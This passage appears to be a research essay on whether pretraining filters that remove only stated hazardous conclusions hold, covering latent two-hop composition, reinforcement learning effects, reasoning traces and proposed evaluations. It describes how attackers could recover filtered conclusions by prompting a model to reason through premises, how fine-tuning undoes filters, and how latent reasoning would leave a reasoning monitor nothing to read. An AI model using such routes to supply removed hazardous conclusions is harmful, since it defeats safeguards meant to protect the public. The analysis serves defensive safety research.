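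Written reasoning also helps a model recall individual facts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compares reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following ones on questions about hierarchically organised knowledge. Prompting the ordinary models to work through the hierarchy before answering closed most of the gap, so the reasoning models' advantage seems to come from how they retrieve facts rather than from having learned more of them. Reasoning models still don't retrieve facts as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the recall of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by a little over one percentage point on two sets of trivia and general-knowledge questions, and RL could train models to do better.

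These changes make a conclusion-only filter less effective, even if models never get better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. A reasoning model writes out steps without being asked, so it may find and combine the premises for a user who wouldn't have known to ask for them.

### Does a single forward pass improve too?

To find out whether RL improves latent composition, researchers need to test the same model without CoT before and after RL. Yang, Zang and colleagues made this comparison for single facts in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026). They rewarded models for correct direct answers to factual questions and removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions.

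| Model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 23% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35% | 50% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions barely changed Llama's score (29%). RL didn't teach the models the test facts, since those facts never appeared in its training questions. It raised the probability of answers the models had rarely given. With 256 attempts per question, the models did almost as well before RL as after it.

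After RL, a model's first choice was correct on 6% to 13% of the questions it had previously failed in all 128 attempts. So a developer who never sees an unwanted conclusion in 128 samples can't be sure that the model won't produce it after later training, even if that training never rewards the conclusion.

Better recall could raise two-hop accuracy even if the model became no better at combining facts. Suppose a model recalls each fact as often as Llama did here, and that recalling one fact is independent of recalling the other. It would recall both facts for 9% of two-hop questions before RL (0.30 × 0.30) and for 21% afterwards (0.46 × 0.46). If latent composability stayed at 10%, accuracy would rise from 0.9% to 2.1%.

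These experiments used one-hop questions, and the models wrote no reasoning during RL. The results show that RL can change what a forward pass retrieves, but not that ordinary reasoning training does so.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied RL with written reasoning. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much each answer depended on the reasoning before it. To do this, they cut the reasoning off after k tokens and recorded p_k, the probability that the model would still give its final answer. Their score averages the difference between p_k and p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

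CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal. If a model needs its reasoning, p_k stays low until late in the text and the score is high. If the model has settled on an answer from the start, the score is close to zero.

For Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, the score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The researchers then trained separate copies to answer directly. On tasks where the answer barely depended on the reasoning, and where another model couldn't work out the answer from the reasoning alone, the direct copies did about as well, averaging 5 points higher. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned in writing did 18 points better.

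So a model can write out reasoning throughout RL and still improve mainly at answering without it. This is the best evidence here that RL on written reasoning also improves the forward pass, but it comes from puzzles such as rotating a grid of numbers, not from tasks that use remembered facts. Yu and colleagues think the model learned shortcuts on some of these puzzles, and a shortcut for rotating grids would not help it recall who John Lennon's wife was.

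### Why comparing releases isn't enough

Comparing two published models can't isolate the effect of RL, though it is easier than training one. In tests by Brauer and colleagues, for example, the reasoning-trained Kimi K2.5 did better than Kimi K2 on sums of two remembered facts without CoT. But K2.5 may have learned more facts or trained on different text, and the researchers ran the two models in different set-ups.

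A fair test would continue training three copies of the same checkpoint, one using RL with written reasoning, one using RL on direct answers, and one using an equal amount of ordinary training. All three would then answer the same two-hop questions without CoT, with SOCRATES's controls for known facts and shortcuts.

Even then, a model trained for months to write before it answers may do badly when it has to answer immediately, simply because it hasn't been trained to do so recently. Including a few examples of direct answers in the prompt, or briefly fine-tuning all the copies on unrelated direct answers, would reduce this problem. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy caused by the format could hide an improvement in composition.

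The studies of RL and recall suggest that a side effect is most likely in models that already combine two facts latently some of the time. RL strengthens successes that already occur, so it would have almost nothing to reinforce in a model that never does this. Yang and colleagues saw a similar failure on SimpleQA, a set of very hard factual questions, where models started at about 4% to 5% and RL brought no meaningful gain. A model that already answers half of two-hop questions directly would give RL many more successes to reinforce. Results from small models that score zero may therefore be poor evidence of what RL would do to the largest ones.

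### Is there any pressure to skip the steps?

A sceptic can argue that reasoning training should not change latent composition. A model that writes "The performer is John Lennon" can then look up his wife in a new forward pass and will usually be right. It gets the full reward, so training doesn't push it to learn to do both lookups in one pass. The 18-point advantage for written reasoning in the experiments by Yu and colleagues supports this argument, because it appeared on tasks where the model used what it wrote.

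RL during pretraining makes the argument more precise. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has a model reason in writing about the next token of a text and rewards it for predicting the token correctly. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the written thought only for what it adds:

reward = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

Here p is the model's prediction after the thought, and p̄ is the prediction of a slightly older, averaged copy of the model without any thought. Suppose the text is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and the next token is "Yoko". If the copy gives "Yoko" a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it 0.8 after a thought about Lennon, the reward is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. If the copy already gives "Yoko" a probability of 0.7, the reward for the same thought is only about 0.13.

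This method therefore rewards thoughts mainly where the model would fail in a single pass. It also updates the model only through the tokens of its thoughts, so it never directly trains the model to predict "Yoko" without a thought first. But the same parameters produce the thoughts and the direct predictions, so the training could still change the direct predictions as a side effect.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that the method raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on eight maths and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary continued pretraining on the same tokens raised it to 30.9%. None of the eight benchmarks measures latent composition separately from other skills. Karmim and colleagues suggest that this kind of RL might remedy their models' failure to combine facts, but they didn't test it.

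The sceptic's argument assumes that writing costs the model nothing. Developers have to pay for every token, and they can pass this cost on in training by subtracting a penalty for length:

reward = c − λn

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of reasoning tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. If λ = 0.001 and a model is right 95% of the time after 100 reasoning tokens, its average reward is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Answering without reasoning would earn a higher average reward if the model were still right 90% of the time, but a lower one if it were right only 10% of the time.

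A length penalty therefore pushes a model to skip the steps that it can already almost do without writing them out. Once the model starts to skip them, RL rewards its correct direct answers, and these may become more reliable, as they did for single facts. Latent composition could then spread from easy pairs of facts to harder ones. If the model almost never combines a pair without writing out the steps, only a very large penalty would push it to skip them.

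A shorter chain of thought doesn't prove that a model has learned to do more reasoning without writing it out, because the model may just be repeating itself less. GPT-6 Astra writes shorter chains of thought and also gets better results when it writes no chain of thought at all. A length penalty in training might explain both changes, but so could a deeper architecture.

Developers can also train models to depend more on their written reasoning. When Yu and colleagues added their dependence score to the reward, dependence increased and accuracy stayed about the same. Fine-tuning on 64 good examples of reasoning before RL raised dependence from close to zero to about 0.4 on eight tasks, and also improved accuracy. Many developers fine-tune on written reasoning before RL, so the drop in dependence that the researchers saw with RL alone may be larger than what happens in practice.

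### Training written steps into the forward pass

Developers may also want a model to stop writing its steps, because a direct answer is faster and cheaper. Deng and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). A teacher model solves problems in writing, and a second network learns to predict the teacher's internal states from the question alone. The predicted states then replace the written steps.

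Their later method, in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), is simpler. For example, a model can solve 12 × 34 by writing 48 + 360 and then 408. The researchers first train the model on the whole calculation, then delete some of the intermediate tokens from the training examples and fine-tune it again. After several rounds no intermediate tokens remain, and the model has to go directly from 12 × 34 to 408. At each stage the model has to do only a little more internally than before, whereas a model trained on direct answers from the start has to discover the whole calculation at once.

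Later methods use some hidden steps instead of written ones. CODI, whose hidden steps are continuous thoughts, trains the model to match the result of a whole written solution. *SIM-CoT* (2025) supervises each hidden step separately, which makes training more stable.

Multiplication is a favourable case for learning to work without written steps, because every problem uses the same few rules and the model can practise them on as many examples as it needs. A two-hop question, however, needs a particular second fact, such as whom Lennon married. If the upper layers can look up only facts they have practised looking up there, training the model to answer questions about Lennon's marriage without written steps should help with that marriage but not with other people's.

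Balesni and colleagues' first experiment offers some support for this, because training models on two-hop questions about some invented couples did not help them answer such questions about the others. But the researchers didn't remove the written reasoning steps gradually, and both facts about each couple were invented. Gradual removal might work better on familiar facts, or in a looped model that can use the same stored fact for either hop.

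The main risk to a filter comes from a developer who, to save money, trains a model to answer a very wide range of questions without writing out its reasoning. Millions of such questions could give the model practice at using many ordinary facts as the second step of an inference, including premises that the filter left in. An attacker has less use for this method, because someone who can write training questions about two particular premises already knows how to combine them.

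### Reasoning traces as training text

Developers already train models on reasoning that other models wrote. Yu and colleagues, for instance, took their examples from OpenAI's o3-mini. Training on such reasoning can undo a conclusion-only filter even if latent composition doesn't improve. Suppose a developer has removed every passage that connects "Imagine" with Yoko Ono. An older model that knows both premises can still answer a question about the song by writing "The performer is John Lennon. His wife is Yoko Ono." If the developer adds that answer to the next model's training data without filtering it, the data will again connect the song with Ono.

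How much the next model learns from such a trace probably depends on which parts the developer keeps. A full trace names the bridge entity, and sentences that name it did not help Karmim and colleagues' small models on their own. If the developer keeps only the question and the final answer, the text omits the bridge entity, like the sentences that did help, and also states the conclusion directly.

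Full traces also carry a risk, because Llama 3 8B did learn from documents that contained both facts. Its ordinary pretraining and its practice at giving direct two-hop answers about other people may explain why it succeeded where Karmim and colleagues' small models failed. A large model with the same advantages might learn a direct association between the song and Ono from a trace that never mentions them in the same sentence.

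The size of this risk depends on the questions that produce the traces. RL with automatically checked answers is most common in maths and code, where few solutions would mention the premises of a hazardous conclusion in biology. Traces from science questions or from conversations with users are more likely to contain them. A developer can also run the original filter on this text, but has to apply it to the question, reasoning and answer together rather than to each sentence separately.

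## Whether a filter that removes only stated conclusions will hold

Filtering a stated conclusion out of reasoning traces keeps it out of the next model's training data, but can't stop that model from working it out when a user asks. Most leading models can now write out their reasoning before they answer, so the effect of a conclusion-only filter depends first on whether the model has to answer without doing so.

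### How many removed conclusions come back

Suppose a developer removes every statement of 1,000 conclusions from the training data, and the finished model knows both premises for 600 of them. Someone asks the model a two-hop question about each conclusion. The table applies the rates that Yang and colleagues measured for GPT-4o in 2024 with SOCRATES, their test that controls for shortcuts.

| How the model answers | Rate | Conclusions recovered, out of 600 |
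|---|---|---|
| Directly, bridge is a year | 5.7% | 34 |
| Directly, average of all questions | 7.6% | 46 |
| Directly, bridge is a country | 84.5% | 507 |
| With chain of thought | 92.8% | 557 |

At the average rate, the model still reaches 46 of the 600 filtered conclusions when it answers directly, and 557 when it writes out its reasoning. Most of the 46 are among the 557, because GPT-4o got almost no questions right without written reasoning but wrong with it.

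These numbers are only illustrative. They depend on four assumptions: the removed conclusions resemble SOCRATES questions, the filter caught every statement of them, the model gets one attempt at each question, and it never guesses any of the other 400. The rate for countries is especially uncertain, because only 166 of the 7,232 questions have a country as the bridge, and all but seven of those ask for a national anthem or a numeric country code. Years are the bridge in 96% of the questions, so the average is close to the rate for years. A developer who filters chemistry or biology has no measured rate for the bridges that matter in those fields.

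### Does someone have to think of the link first?

A defender of the filter can reply that the 92.8% depends on someone asking the right question. "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" specifies which two lookups to make and in what order. If the user doesn't ask about the connection and the model doesn't try combining the two facts on its own, it won't reach the conclusion, however well it reasons in writing.

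Every SOCRATES question states both relations the model must combine, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would find a useful chain of facts when someone asks only about a goal.

But people often ask two-hop questions without realising it. Someone who asks which solvent removes the coating on a certain machine part may not know what the coating is, so they describe this bridge entity instead of naming it, and the model can look it up.

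A model that reasons in writing can also search for a chain. If it considers 20 relations for each entity, there are 20 × 20 = 400 two-hop chains from a starting point, and at 30 tokens each the model could write them all out in 12,000 tokens. If the user has stated a goal, the model can list 20 facts about the starting point and 20 about the goal, then look for an entity that appears in both lists. This takes 40 lookups instead of 400, although the reversal curse may make it harder to work backwards from the goal. For three hops, a full search takes 8,000 chains and 240,000 tokens. The model also has to recognise which chain is useful, an ability that none of the two-hop tests measures.

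The reply is therefore strongest for long chains and for conclusions nobody is looking for. It is weaker for the conclusions a developer would filter, because the developer has to know what someone could use a conclusion for to put it on the list, and a user with that purpose is likely to ask about it.

### What happens to models trained on filtered data

The strongest published results for filtering come from removing a whole subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dual-use biology. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for knowledge about bioweapons. A model can do well on this test without knowing the subject, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% when chance is 25%. The researchers therefore also had the models rate each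 answer without seeing the others, and on this version the filtered models scored at about chance.

The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as many steps as models with safeguards added after training.

The filter did not help when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking, a further round of training that scrambles how a model processes harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

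This experiment shows that a filtered model can use missing information once that information is in its context. It doesn't test whether the model can combine two premises, because each abstract contained the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning can add the premises to its context itself.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from only a small subset of documents. A conclusion that follows from two ordinary facts may be precise, but a model can learn it without the few documents that state it. The two facts may appear in thousands of documents that the filter leaves in.

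Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Filtering lowered their model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 points. The remaining two thirds could come from documents that the filter missed, from test-taking tricks, or from inference based on the science left in the data, and the experiment can't distinguish between these.

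*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering works better on larger models. When medical tokens were removed, a model with 1.8 billion parameters needed about 7,000 times as much computation to reach the same level in medicine. This seems to conflict with the worry that better models will fill in what a filter removes.

### Why a filter can seem to work better while getting easier to undo

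Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, explain how both could be true. They trained models on chess games and other kinds of text, but stopped training them to predict some of the tokens relevant to a chosen skill, though the models could still read those tokens. In chess, the skill was getting out of check, or responding legally to an attack on the king.

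They compared models at the same background loss L, which is the prediction error on everything except the withheld skill. A lower L means that the model has made more general progress. If f is the share of the skill's training targets that the researchers kept, the formula for a given chess position is

odds(L, f) = f × odds(L, 1) + (1 − f) × odds(L, 0)

The odds are the model's probability of making a legal escape divided by its probability of leaving the king in danger. Suppose a model trained on all the targets has odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of escaping, and a model trained on none has even odds, or a 50% chance. A model trained on 10% of the targets would then have odds of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, or a 64% chance. A filter that misses a tenth of the relevant material can therefore lose a substantial part of its effect.

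The formula also worked for language models with 7 billion parameters trained on only 30% of the tokens stating a country's capital. Its predictions were off by 0.14 in log odds, less than half the difference between two training runs. For most of the other skills, the formula needed extra fitted parameters.

As the chess models improved, the rest of the data contributed less compared with the skill's own targets. Models that lacked those targets therefore fell further behind models that had them, which fits the trend in medicine. But when Marosi and Antal restored the targets, the most advanced version of each chess model learned the skill with less than 1% of the tokens a new model would need. Even counting the steps needed to restart training, the figure was at most 7.5%. The amount of retraining needed also fell as the models improved.

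For a developer, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models is a poor measure of safety. The gap can widen even as the filtered model gets better at something dangerous, because the unfiltered model may be improving faster.

These experiments also show that general progress did not fully teach chess models that they must escape check. Some models trained only on games without checks. When they faced the first check of a new game, the legal reply they rated most likely was the move actually played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on unfiltered data. But a model that had read replies to check without training to predict them still put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, even though it could identify the best escape. The rest of the training data only hints at the rule that a player must escape, whereas the premises of a two-hop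 conclusion fully imply that conclusion.

### Has anyone kept the premises and tested the conclusion?

None of these four studies removed only stated conclusions. Three filtered by subject, and Marosi and Antal withheld training on particular skills. Their test with capitals comes closest because it concerns single facts, but they did not keep a pair of premises from which the model could derive each capital.

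AI companies may have run such tests without publishing them. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on the dual-use biology study, said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for this research but avoid revealing details of their pretraining.

Yang and colleagues did find a natural version of the experiment in OLMo 7B. They had all of its training text in order, so they could confirm that no training sequence mentioned both the head and answer entities of the questions they studied. A perfect conclusion-only filter would produce the same situation. For 110 questions, the model had learned both facts at some point in training and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of these (12%) correctly without CoT at some point, and for 12 of the 13 it had learned both single facts first.

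The 12% is a generous count because it includes every question the model got right at any of the 557 checkpoints tested. But the model is small by current standards, and it combined some facts even though nothing in its training text connected the ends of the chain.

Researchers could test this directly by training three models of the same design: one on all the data, one on data without the stated conclusions, and one on data without the conclusions and without one premise of each. Comparing the first two would show what the conclusion-only filter achieves, and comparing the last two would show how often a model still reaches the removed conclusions by combining their premises. Academic researchers could do this with harmless facts and models of about 7 billion parameters, since O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of nearly that size from scratch.

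### Conclusions hidden in scattered evidence

A conclusion can also follow from many small hints instead of two exact premises. *Connecting the Dots* fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on facts about five cities with code names such as "City 50337". For each one, the training data included about 5,000 statements giving its approximate distance or direction from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked directly which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time.

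The model could also use what it had inferred to answer further questions. When asked to choose a food eaten in the unnamed city, it gave the right one a probability of 57%, even though the other options came from neighbouring countries. The researchers count this as two-hop reasoning because the model has to work out the country first.

Other hidden facts required combining even more evidence. In one task, the model had to learn a coin's bias from individual flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. Based on the probabilities they gave, 22 of 24 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4 identified the right coin.

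The models seem to make these inferences during training, not when someone asks. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when it was given up to 200 of the distance statements in its prompt and no chain of thought. So the argument that someone has to think of the link first doesn't apply here. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris makes thousands of distances easier to predict, so training rewards the model for working it out. Training on two separate sentences about Lennon gives no such reward, because a model can predict both without connecting "Imagine" with Ono.

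*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) compares this result with Betley and colleagues' finding that models can infer and describe behaviour they learned through fine-tuning.

These abilities are still far from reconstructing a dangerous laboratory method. *Connecting the Dots* gave the models thousands of uniform examples of each hidden fact, whereas hints in ordinary training data are mixed with much irrelevant text. The paper found the ability unreliable and considered the models of the time unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in all four tasks used to compare them, and both models are now several generations old.

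### Which removed conclusions are most exposed

A developer can sort the conclusions on the list by how easily a model could reach them. The easiest to reach need only two hops, go through a common entity such as a country, and have a second premise that ordinary text often uses as a step in a longer inference. A conclusion is also easier to reach if both premises often appear in the same document, if it is easy to guess, or if it comes from comparing two facts instead of chaining them.

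A model is less likely to infer a removed conclusion if the conclusion needs four or more hops, goes through an obscure intermediate entity, or has a second premise that appears in the data only as a plain statement. A looped design could remove that last protection. An obscure entity protects only against answers given without written reasoning, because GPT-4o's success varied much less with the type of intermediate entity when it reasoned in writing.

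Sorting the conclusions in this way can make a filter more effective. Suppose that, of the 600 conclusions with known premises, 60 go through bridges as easy for the model as countries, and the other 540 go through bridges as hard as years. A model with GPT-4o's rates would directly recover about 51 of the 60 and 31 of the 540. The developer could cut direct recoveries from about 82 to 31 by also removing one premise for each of the 60, as long as no other route leads to the same conclusions. With written reasoning, however, the model would still recover about 501 of the other 540.

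### Testing each new model

A developer who relies on such a filter has to retest it for every new model, because a change in design or training can turn a score of zero into a high one. The developer should also retest after reasoning training, which can make the model more likely to give answers it rarely gave before.

Real hazardous conclusions are probably too few to give reliable rates, and researchers can't share them freely. Before training, the developer should therefore add several hundred harmless conclusions to the removal list, so that the same filter removes them from the training data. These should resemble the hazardous conclusions in number of hops and in how common their bridge entities are.

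Once the model is ready, the first step is to check which premises it knows. This check should use several wordings and allow written reasoning, because models often store facts that they fail to state directly. If the check is too strict, the test will leave out pairs of facts that the model could combine.

The next step is to look for shortcuts. Developers can do this better than outside researchers because they can search their own training data for documents that mention both ends of a chain. They can also remove part of the question to see whether the model is guessing. When Yang and colleagues left out such controls, average latent composability was about three times as high.

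A researcher would discard the questions that fail these checks, but a developer should report them separately. If a model states an unwanted conclusion, it matters little to the user whether the model combined two facts or remembered a document that the filter missed. The developer needs to know which happened, though, because a better filter can remove the missed document but can't stop the model from combining facts.

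Each question should then go to the model under several conditions.

| Condition | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | Whether the model can reach the conclusion at once |
| Direct answer after filler tokens | Whether extra room to compute helps |
| Direct answer with more loops, for a looped model | Whether extra depth helps |
| Direct answer, 100 or more attempts | Whether the model sometimes gives an answer that later training could strengthen |
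| Written reasoning, with both links named in the question | Whether the model can combine the premises in writing |
| Written reasoning, with only the goal named | Whether the model finds the link by itself |

The last condition would provide the missing evidence on whether someone has to think of the link first.

The developer should decide in advance what result would count as failure, because it will be tempting to explain away a bad score once the model is finished and a release date is close. Suppose the limit is recovering 1% of the harmless conclusions by answering directly. If the model recovers none of n conclusions, and the results for different questions are independent, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the model meets the 1% limit therefore takes about 300 conclusions with known premises, even if it recovers none of them. At GPT-4o's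 rate for conclusions involving years, a model would recover about 17 of 300 and clearly fail.

The limit should apply separately to each type of bridge, because a low average can hide a high rate for one type, like the rate for countries. With six types, the developer would need about 1,800 conclusions. For the real hazardous conclusions, a single confirmed recovery should count as failure.

A passing score can still hide partial progress. The developer can look for it as Balesni and colleagues did, by checking whether the loss is lower on correct answers than on shuffled ones.

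### A partial delay

The strongest argument for a conclusion-only filter is that it gains some time with little downside. At GPT-4o's average rate, it would keep more than 90% of the conclusions with known premises out of direct answers. Marosi and Antal also found that withholding training data delays a skill by an amount predictable from smaller models, although they measured the delay in terms of general progress rather than months.

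The filter could also let a monitor that reads the model's reasoning catch the conclusion, but only if the developer uses such a monitor and the model writes down the steps that matter.

A filter that removes only stated conclusions may not hold, because users can let a model reason its way to them. At GPT-4o's rates, the model would recover 557 of the 600 conclusions, so a second safeguard would have to catch nearly all of those. As models get better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning, more of the conclusions will also appear in direct answers, which give a monitor no written steps to read.

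A conclusion-only filter also doesn't obstruct an attacker in the same way as removing a whole subject. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training data may be the hardest part of restoring a missing subject, and note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. An attacker who wants a conclusion whose premises are still in the model doesn't need such a dataset and only has to ask a good question and let the model think it through.

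The risk of relying on the filter also depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add a classifier that checks answers for the removed conclusions, and it can restrict or withdraw the model if a new way of prompting elicits them. Once people have downloaded the model's parameters, the developer can do neither. The filter would then have to withstand every prompting and fine-tuning method that anyone discovers for as long as people use the model.
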